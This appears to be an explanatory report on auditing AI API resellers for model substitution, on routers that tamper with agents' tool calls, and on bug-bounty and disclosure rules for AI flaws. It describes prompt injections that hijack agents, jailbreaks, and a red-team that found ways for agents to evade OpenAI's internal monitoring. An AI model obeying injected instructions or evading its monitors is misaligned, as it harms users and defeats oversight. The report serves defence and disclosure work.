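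Fingerprints have similar limits. Earlier research cited by Cai and colleagues found that trained classifiers can tell different models' writing apart about 98% of the time. But when Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to separate a model from its compressed version, accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name is even less reliable, because a reseller can add a system prompt telling it to give another.

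Some providers also return the model's scores for possible next tokens. These scores are more sensitive to small changes in the weights, but the auditor needs a reference copy of the model to use them, which rules out most proprietary models. Anthropic's API did not return these scores when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025.

### How many questions an audit needs

The simplest method is to give the reseller an exam and compare its score with the official one. Suppose the official model answers 84% of medical questions correctly and a weaker model 37%, roughly the two scores in the reseller audit. If the reseller diverts 20% of requests at random, its expected accuracy is

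0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 37% = 74.6%.

The auditor must choose how often to risk accusing an honest reseller, commonly 5%, and how often to catch a dishonest one, say 80%. The second figure is the test's power. If the auditor already knows the official accuracy and looks only for a lower score, the standard approximation for the number of questions is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.84 × 0.16) + 0.842 × √(0.746 × 0.254)) / (0.84 − 0.746)]² ≈ 106.

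The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard normal values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. With 106 questions, an honest reseller should get about 89 right and the dishonest one about 79. The auditor would flag a reseller that got 82 or fewer right.

| Share of requests diverted | Expected accuracy | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.5% | 19 |
| 20% | 74.6% | 106 |
| 10% | 79.3% | 403 |
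| 5% | 81.7% | 1,562 |

Halving the share diverted roughly quadruples the number of questions the auditor needs. If the auditor also has to measure the official service's accuracy with a separate sample, the 20% case needs about 229 questions for each service instead of 106. These calculations assume the answers are independent, so repeating the same few questions gives less evidence than asking new ones.

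The choice of questions matters even more. Qwen2.5-7B, the closest match for what service H sold as GPT-4o-mini, scored 42.93% on a set of hard science questions, and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61%. An auditor would need about 5,400 such questions to detect a complete replacement. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%, so a few dozen such problems would probably be enough.

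Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, chose questions that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 usually got right and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They simulated diversion by mixing saved answers to 25 questions, each asked five times. When Claude Haiku 4.5's answers replaced 10% of Opus 5's, their rule flagged 94.1% of the simulated resellers. That is much better than the table would suggest for 125 answers, because the named model almost never missed these questions.

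The same approach flagged only 4% of cases when 25% of Astra's answers came from a closer substitute, GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family. Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers tested the approach on the same saved answers from the cheaper models that they had used to choose the questions.

### A reseller that recognises the test

These calculations all assume that the reseller treats test questions like any other prompts. This is a poor assumption for public benchmarks, because anyone can download the questions. Cai and colleagues describe a reseller that compares each incoming prompt with known tests, then sends matches to the real model and all other prompts to the cheaper one.

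In the medical example, this reseller scores 84% on the exam, however many questions the auditor asks. The test flags it 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest service. Yet the reseller could send every ordinary request to the weaker model, giving paying customers 37% accuracy. If it recognises only nine in ten test questions and diverts 20% of the rest, 2% of the test questions reach the weaker model, and the auditor needs about 9,500 questions to detect the diversion.

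The obvious countermeasure is to use new, unpublished questions that look like the customer's normal requests. The shop with the support assistant could include in its daily traffic some real parcel queries whose answers it already knows. It would have to keep replacing them, because a reseller can save every prompt it receives. The reseller may still recognise the test if the auditor uses an obvious exam format or a new account for every check.

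### Checks that need the provider's help

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip that the machine's owner cannot secretly read or alter. The chip can sign a statement identifying the software and weights it has loaded, which the customer can compare with published values. A reseller therefore can't pass this check by recognising test questions. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way and lost less than 3% of total throughput with 64 simultaneous requests, but about 15% with a single request.

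The customer has to trust the chip's maker and know what the correct values are. For a proprietary model, the model's maker would have to supply those values. The signed statement would also have to cover the reply, or a relay could alter the reply afterwards. A reseller that hides its upstream route is unlikely to offer such a statement voluntarily.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes SumMark, a method for providers that agree to an audit but will not open their servers. It uses the short summary of a model's reasoning that some services show next to the answer. An auditor uses a secret key to choose a different set of words for each model, about 30% of its vocabulary. A small add-on trained for that model makes its summaries use those words slightly more often. The auditor later counts them in a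 published summary and checks whether the total fits the model that the provider named.

The researchers set SumMark to wrongly flag an honest provider 1% of the time. At that setting it detected, on average, 99.9% of substitutions in maths, 97.5% in general questions and 100% in programming. The models had only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

Rewriting the summaries with a translation step reduced the detection rate in maths to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case. A cheating provider could also train a substitute to imitate the marked summaries, and its imitations passed the test up to 63% of the time. SumMark tests only the summary, so a provider could use the named model to write the summary and a cheaper one to write the answer.

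### What repeated tests of 20 relays found

The most recent audit, which Wu and colleagues published in November 2026, covers 20 services that have an English website, accept cards or PayPal, and sell GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The accuracy test flagged seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. In the earlier audit, Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and loss of accuracy, but 24 endpoints is a small sample for detecting one. A low price seems to be a reason for suspicion, but paying the full price does not guarantee the real model.

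The team repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of service and model. Nine failed both times, five failed only the first time and two failed only the second, so a service that passes one audit may fail the next. One full-price service answered as accurately as the official Astra in the first round but was 25 points worse in the second. Some of its replies said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while others answered the same question correctly. This suggests that an older model handled part of the traffic.

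Another flagged service seemed to add a coding assistant's instructions to each request, which could explain its lower accuracy without any change of model. Wu and colleagues therefore report "behavioral inconsistency" and do not accuse any service of substituting models.

### What a relay can read and change

A relay can harm a customer even when it uses the right model. Encryption protects a request on its way to the relay and again on its way to the provider, but the relay decrypts it in between. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the full text of every prompt, reply and tool result therefore exists inside the relay. That is also true of an honest routing service. A customer who sends a contract or a password through a relay has to trust its operator not to keep a copy, and testing the answers cannot show whether the operator has kept one.

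Relays can also change what they forward. For one short question, OpenAI's API counted 36 input tokens, while three of the relays in Wu and colleagues' study reported about 4,400. The extra tokens may have come from a long hidden system prompt, or the relays may have reported a false number. At least one of the three charged for the extra tokens. Four relays also returned tool calls after the researchers turned tools off, which the official APIs never did.

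Changes to tool calls are the most dangerous, because a coding agent may run them on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls. Another 17 routers used AWS credentials the researchers had planted in their traffic, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet.

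Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes how two routers avoided detection. One changed nothing until it had handled 50 requests, and the other targeted sessions in which an agent ran commands without asking the user, so a short trial would have missed both.

Liu and colleagues found that about 2% of routers altered tool calls. Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 replies, but this does not contradict the earlier result. They sent no planted credentials or long histories, never ran a tool, and tested a different kind of service from the free routers and marketplace sellers in the earlier study. The 2% figure also depends heavily on where the researchers looked, and it leaves out routers that only copied data and did not use it while the researchers were watching.

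Even an honest reseller may pass requests to a dishonest one, and customers normally know only the first relay in the chain. To study this, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys and waited for others to use them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens of traffic, which included 99 credentials and 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, and the researchers could have altered any of those commands.

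Companies that run their own router avoid the reseller, but the router itself can be compromised. Help Net Security reported that in March 2026 attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used router, and could read every request and reply on the affected systems.

Customers can protect themselves by having the harness refuse any command not on an approved list, whichever model seems to have proposed it. They can also keep a log that nobody can alter. Neither measure shows whether the model wrote the command. A provider's digital signature on each tool call would show this, but Liu and colleagues found no provider that enforced such a check. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* suggests running the router inside a trusted execution environment, which would keep its operator from reading the traffic.

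### Flaws reported against the wrong model

Resold access also makes security research less reliable. Suppose a researcher buys GPT-5 access from a reseller, finds a prompt that gets round the model's safety training and reports the flaw to OpenAI. If the answers came from another model, OpenAI may be unable to reproduce the flaw and may dismiss the report. The other model's maker doesn't get the report, so its users remain exposed. The flaw could also come from instructions that the reseller added, which would make it an application-level fault that neither maker can fix.

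Testing through a reseller can also make the official model look safer than it is. A researcher who ran the reversed-text attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash through a reseller would have measured a harmfulness of about 0.67, below the official model's 0.90. A company that relied on this result might decide it needed fewer safeguards.

Nobody knows how many published findings are wrong because a reseller served a different model from the one it named. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the experiments in the 187 papers, partly to avoid exposing individual researchers, and some of the resellers may have served the right model at the time. They don't consider using a reseller misconduct in itself, since many of the researchers who do so work where the official APIs are unavailable.

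They recommend that researchers publish the exact API address, the date and the claimed model version, keep the raw replies, and repeat identity checks throughout the experiment. These records would help others investigate a doubtful result, but repeating the main finding through the official API is much stronger evidence. Researchers who can't get official access could ask a co-author in a supported country to run those requests, or use an open-weight model on their own computers.

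## What AI companies let outside researchers test and report

Researchers who have reached the right model still need permission to test it and a company that will accept their report. Both are harder to get when several companies run different parts of one product.

Suppose a security researcher asks a shop's AI assistant about a parcel and mistypes the order number. The assistant replies with another customer's name, address and purchases. The shop built the assistant on a hosted model and used another company's connector to link it to the shop's order system.

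### Who should get the report

The shop may assume that the connector checks who is asking. The connector's maker can say that the shop gave it a token with access to every order and never passed on the customer's identity. The model provider can say that its model only proposed the lookup and the shop's harness ran it. All three may be right about their own products, as Salesloft, Salesforce and Google may have been after the Drift thefts.

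It is still best to report the flaw to the shop first, because the shop knows which customer has logged in and can refuse to look up anyone else's order, whatever the model proposes. If the connector cannot receive a customer's identity, its maker should also hear about the flaw, because other shops would have the same problem. The model provider can do the least, since even a more cautious model would sometimes make mistakes.

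The researcher also needs permission to confirm the flaw, and a company can normally give it only for its own systems. The shop can allow tests of its website, but not of an order system that another company hosts. Under Google's bounty rules, for example, Google cannot authorise tests of sites that its vendors or partners run, even if they carry Google's brand. Google also does not authorise tests of its Cloud customers' applications, although the customers can. If the shop rents its servers from Google, the researcher therefore still needs the shop's permission.

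The researcher can at least avoid seeing more strangers' data by placing orders from two accounts of their own at the shop and trying to read one account's order from the other. Zhou and colleagues took a similar precaution by using their own accounts to test MCP servers' logins.

### What 264 vendors accept

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 companies from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. It found no channel for reporting security problems, not even an email address, at 96 of the companies (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI in their disclosure policies. Companies that make models did best, with 8% lacking a channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science and machine learning platforms.

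The researchers then counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type of AI flaw. The table shows the main types, including jailbreaking (getting round a model's safety rules) and hallucination (making up false information).

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
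| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These shares come from the paper's counts, because its text gives two different percentages for harmful output (42% and 45%) and for hallucination (14% and 17%).

The leaked order is an authorisation flaw, which no policy excluded. But the counts are very small. If one of the eight exclusions for jailbreaking became an acceptance, the acceptance rate would rise from 27% to 36%. The 100% acceptance rate for authorisation flaws comes from eight mentions in a survey of 264 companies, and a company that lists such flaws at all probably wants them reported.

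A policy that does not mention AI may still cover an AI product. Cursor's policy did not mention AI, but the company fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. When a policy omits AI, researchers can't tell in advance how the company will respond to their reports.

Piao and colleagues divide the companies into three postures:

- **Proactive (46 companies).** Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, actively encourage AI reports and explain what they want. Another 29 merely list AI products or flaws in their ordinary policies, and eight send AI problems to a separate address without offering a reward.
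- **Silent (115).** These companies accept security reports, but their own policies do not cover AI. Of these, 49 use a bounty platform whose submission form has categories for AI flaws.
- **Restrictive (103).** Only seven of these explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 are the companies with no channel, so "restrictive" may make many of them sound more hostile than they are.

The survey leaves out businesses like the shop, which add a chatbot to an existing website using bought parts. Piao and colleagues' preliminary look suggests that such firms have not yet adopted policies on AI flaws. The researcher with the leaked order may therefore have to write to the shop's customer service address, where staff may not understand the message.

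### Why companies refuse some reports

Piao and colleagues also recorded companies' reasons for excluding AI flaws. They counted eight exclusions for lack of demonstrable impact, seven because the behaviour was normal for a language model, and five because nobody could reproduce it consistently. In four cases the company accepted a low risk, and in two it could not patch the flaw directly.

Some of the reasons for excluding jailbreaks from bug bounties are sound. A customer who persuades a shop's AI assistant to write a rude poem has affected only their own session, and Google gives this as a reason for rejecting jailbreaks. Google also thinks fully preventing them may be infeasible. Bounties work best when each payment leads to a repair, but a company that paid for every successful jailbreak could pay hundreds of people for demonstrating the same weakness.

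Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an "abuse risk", which is often inherent to a useful feature. For instance, the shop's assistant needs to send email, so the shop can't simply remove that ability, but it can limit how many messages the assistant sends and to whom.

The reasons for excluding jailbreaks from ordinary bug bounties are weaker when the output could harm people outside the chat. Instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, for example, may appear only in the tester's session but put others at risk if someone uses them. Some model companies therefore run separate programmes for the most serious jailbreaks.

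Bounty exclusions also leave companies with less information about the failures the public notices most. In Piao and colleagues' comparison, toxic content and false or misleading information made up 47% of publicly reported AI incidents. The incident database relies heavily on news reports, so it probably misses many technical flaws that companies quietly fixed. Even so, a company that excludes harmful output from its bounty needs another way to learn about it.

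### Bounty rules at four companies

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems that may not count as conventional security vulnerabilities. It pays for attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs campaigns for particular dangers. Accepted applicants to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), for example, could win $25,000 for one prompt that made the model answer all five biological safety questions.

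Google launched a dedicated AI bug bounty in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two injections among the flaws that qualify. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Both accounts can be right if Google pays for the harm an injection causes and not for the injection alone.

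Anthropic limits its main bug bounty to its infrastructure and code, and asks people to email it about jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Its separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers "universal" jailbreaks, which work reliably for any forbidden request. These jailbreaks must get past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, an additional safeguard against forbidden content.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of Copilot, pays $250 to $30,000. It excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker, attempts to reveal the system prompt, and cases where the model only simulates running code.

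| Company | Main AI flaws it pays for | What it excludes or handles elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hijacked agents that leak data or cause harm | Ordinary jailbreaks |
| Google | Harmful actions and data theft through its AI products | Injections and jailbreaks as such |
| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code; universal jailbreaks | Other jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations |
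| Microsoft | Copilot flaws that affect users' security | Injections that affect only the tester; flaws in OpenAI's models |

The four companies' policies are more alike than their wording suggests. All four give priority to attacks that harm someone other than the tester, and three treat the most dangerous jailbreaks or the resulting actions as special cases. However, the leaked order probably would not qualify under any of these programmes, because the shop's assistant is not the provider's product. Microsoft explicitly excluded agents that users had built insecurely from its Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty, which it ran for participants in a hacking event in February and March 2026. This limit is reasonable because Microsoft could not repair a customer's badly designed agent without taking control of it.

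### Flaws in other companies' parts

The rules differ more when the faulty part belongs to a supplier. In December 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would pay for any critical vulnerability with a direct and demonstrable effect on its online services, whoever owns the code. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft expands bug bounty scheme to include third-party software* explains that the scheme covers outside code with no bounty of its own, and that Microsoft may write the patch or help the owner write it.

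This policy suits connectors well, because whoever finds a flaw doesn't have to work out which company is responsible before reporting it. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, the policy has led to more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in awards. That is about 4% of the $20 million Microsoft paid in bounties over the year, so the wider scope seems affordable for Microsoft, though a small company could hardly promise to repair all its suppliers' software.

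Microsoft makes an exception for OpenAI's models and tells researchers to report flaws in them directly to OpenAI. Some reports could end up being accepted by neither company. For example, a researcher might find that a model in Copilot is unusually likely to obey instructions in a web page, but not yet be able to show harm to another user. Microsoft may send the researcher to OpenAI, whose bounty for hijacked agents covers OpenAI's own products. OpenAI could still accept the report, because it considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy, but a general weakness in the model may not have such a remedy.

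OpenAI accepts attacks that involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but testers must follow the terms of any third party. For example, if ChatGPT can reach a courier's MCP server but the courier forbids automated testing, OpenAI's permission doesn't override that ban. A researcher can often avoid the problem by setting up their own server with invented parcels. This would show whether ChatGPT follows malicious instructions in a parcel record, but not whether the courier's real server lets strangers add them.

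### How much proof a report needs

OpenAI requires a reported agent hijack to work at least 50% of the time, so that its engineers don't spend time on results they can't reproduce. But the rule is a poor measure of danger because an attacker can try repeatedly. If an attack works 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, sending four emails to the same person gives a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one will work.

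The number of trials matters too. If a company ran ten trials and applied the limit strictly, an attack that works half the time would have a 38% chance of being rejected, because it would succeed fewer than five times. Researchers can reduce the risk of a wrong rejection by reporting all their attempts, including the failures, and by making the attack as reliable as they can before submitting it.

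Since 20 October 2026, Microsoft (2026) has classified bounty reports as "Complete" or "Not Complete", and complete ones may earn more. A complete report needs clear steps, a reliable and minimal demonstration, the conditions for the attack, its impact, and a technical analysis that gives the root cause "to the extent possible". That qualification is important for AI products because a researcher can show that a shop's AI assistant reveals another customer's order, but only the shop can check whether the harness, the connector or the order system left out the permission check.

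Companies have some reason to ask for more evidence. Google suspended its bounty for open-source software on 1 October 2026 because of a surge in automated submissions, most of them invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google plans an update in early 2027. Its separate AI bounty, which already covered flaws closely tied to its AI products, stayed open. GitHub split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one after a similar surge (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

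If a company received 1,000 reports, 50 of them valid, and needed half an hour to reject each of the others, its engineers would spend 475 hours on reports that lead to no repair. Stricter evidence rules reduce that time, but they favour experienced bounty hunters over an ordinary customer who happens to see a stranger's order. A company could reasonably require full evidence before paying a reward and still read short warnings from anyone.

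### Legal protection for testers

A bounty programme usually gives researchers permission in advance. Outside one, they depend on general law and on the terms that every user accepts.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and the policy may not protect research on other kinds of flaw, such as whether the shop's assistant gives worse service to customers with foreign names. *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, by Cohen and Sherrets, describes HackerOne's request that the department cover good-faith AI research as well. HackerOne runs bounty programmes for other companies, so it benefits when those programmes expand.

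Terms of service are often a more immediate obstacle. Cohen and Sherrets point out that many providers forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of these terms could cover ordinary research. A researcher who asks a model the same question 1,000 times to measure how often it fails might be breaking the ban on automatic data collection. The provider can close the researcher's account without going to court.

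US law forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and the Copyright Office reviews possible exemptions every three years. Researchers, supported by HackerOne, asked for an exemption that would cover testing AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. In October 2024 the Office recommended against it, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from AI companies' control of their own platforms, not from the law on technical locks. A separate exemption for good-faith security research remained. The current exemptions run until October 2027.

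AI companies can change their own rules where those rules obstruct outside research. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers promise good-faith researchers a legal safe harbour, which would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect them from losing their accounts. The technical safe harbour matters because an automated filter may be unable to distinguish a test for dangerous behaviour from misuse. But a criminal could claim to be a researcher, so a company would need some way to check, such as approval by an independent body or an appeal after a suspension.

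HackerOne introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it is meant to cover people who study safety and unexpected behaviour as well as conventional security. The safe harbour can help only where companies adopt it. If a shop adopted it but the maker of its connector did not, a researcher would still be at risk when a test reached the connector.

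Many companies offer researchers no written protection. In Piao and colleagues' survey, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. Overall, roughly 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five, had one. The paper describes disclosure programmes as protecting researchers from prosecution, but most of the policies it surveyed had no clause to that effect.

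*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven US states. Four of the bills had become law by August 2026. None of the ten created an offence for researchers or included a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an AI model. Disclose.io, which promotes such protections, expects the bills to affect researchers indirectly, because developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks have one more reason to make their models refuse requests that look like hacking, even when the user has permission to test a system.

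Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and the legal thresholds give some reason to doubt it. Most of the bills concern events that cause more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than any test of a shop's chatbot would cause. Connecticut's law also defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond it. Developers therefore do not have to plan for authorised tests as a risk, but the law does not stop a model from refusing to help with one.

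### What each kind of access can reveal

Researchers may test only what AI companies permit, and what they can learn depends on their level of access. Each kind of access in the table suits different questions.

| Access | What a researcher can study | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Finished product | The whole chain, including connectors and permissions | Which layer caused a failure |
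| API | The model and the provider's filters, with the researcher's own harness | The weights and changes on the provider's servers |
| Open weights | The model itself, including its internal calculations | Any filters or settings a hosting company adds |
| Employee-like access | Internal systems, records and unreleased models, as agreed | Whatever the company withholds |

The leaked order would show up only in a test of the finished product, because the flaw depends on the shop's permissions. The researcher could then use the API to run the same model in a harness with a proper permission check, which would help isolate the cause.

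Researchers with open weights can run thousands of tests on their own computers without risking an account or a customer's data. Anyone can repeat their work on exactly the same model. But the results may not apply to closed models, as Dziemian and colleagues found with some attacks on Qwen. Public code gives researchers similar freedom, so Huang and colleagues could test MCP servers without touching a live service.

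Two researchers, from the evaluation nonprofit METR and from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR's report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), describes several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. The researchers also learned that, when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error), which no customer could have discovered through ChatGPT or the API.

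OpenAI and Anthropic both made outside researchers' access more regular in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

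METR had access to internal data for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing that evidence. A weaker test through a public API can be more convincing in one respect, because anyone with an account can try to repeat it.

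Inside access also does little to protect the shop's customers. An evaluator at OpenAI or Anthropic could examine the model and its safeguards thoroughly without ever seeing the shop's order system. The two kinds of testing therefore can't replace each other, and a company that invites a few evaluators inside still needs a way for everyone else to report problems.

### One flaw in many products

If 500 shops use the faulty connector, reporting the fault to one of them might protect that shop's customers, but the other 499 shops wouldn't know about it. The connector's maker has to fix the code and tell every shop to install the new version. If the maker doesn't respond, the researcher has no practical way to find all the shops.

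Cohen and Sherrets summarise a paper they helped Longpre and many others write. It proposes a standard form for AI flaw reports, clear rules for testers, safe harbours, and a central hub that would collect reports and share them with the organisations concerned. In the shop's case, the researcher could file one report, and the hub could contact the connector's maker, the model provider and any other affected businesses it could identify.

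Existing databases are poorly suited to reporting security weaknesses to suppliers. Of the nine that Bieringer and colleagues reviewed, three took direct submissions, one used anonymous reports, and five relied on public material such as research papers and news. They also describe the OECD's common format for reporting AI incidents, which has 29 fields covering matters such as who suffered harm. None of the fields focuses on attackers or how they could exploit a weakness. A supplier needs that technical detail to fix the weakness, often before the public needs it.

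Disclose.io's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools* already offers a more modest tool, a lookup service that matches a system to its security contact, disclosure programme and safe-harbour status. It could save the researcher a search through three companies' websites. But it can't make the companies agree on who should fix the flaw, and it will return little for businesses that have published no contact.

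A hub would work best for flaws like the connector's, which have a clear owner and fix. Weaknesses in models are harder to handle. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, classes a flaw as a security vulnerability if it is reproducible, clearly undesirable, likely to help attackers cause harm soon, and open to a specific and feasible technical fix. Transluce gives developers advance notice of these vulnerabilities. It also counts a few severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks, as vulnerabilities, but classes most other problems with a model's behaviour as "behavioral flaws".

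This policy would clearly class the leaked order as a security vulnerability, but probably not a model's general tendency to follow injected instructions, because nobody has a specific fix for it. Notifying the developer in advance would achieve less in that case, since the developer could not promise a repair by a given date and businesses would meanwhile be choosing to rent the model without knowing about the weakness. Publishing how often the model fails, but withholding the prompts that work best, would give buyers most of the information they need without giving attackers ready-made attacks.

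For flaws that companies can repair, a hub would also have to set a disclosure deadline, and these deadlines are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's standard period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, in response to AI's growing ability to find them. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* that Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, will publish details after 90 days whether or not a patch exists, and plans to cut this to 30 days in 2028.

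A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers with similar tools are likely to find the same flaw soon, but it is harder to meet when a repair has to pass through several companies. Google first rejected the report about its exposed API keys and fixed the flaw only after 210 days, although it controlled both the keys and the service. Under a 30-day limit, the details would have become public on 21 December 2025, about six months before the fix.

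The connector's maker might write a patch within 30 days, but each of the 500 shops would still have to test and install it. A hub could set one deadline for the patch and a later one for publishing the technical details, to give the shops time to update. If the maker runs the connector on its own servers, it could also switch off the faulty lookup in the meantime. Customers would have to phone the shop about their parcels for a few days, but nobody could use the assistant to read a stranger's order.
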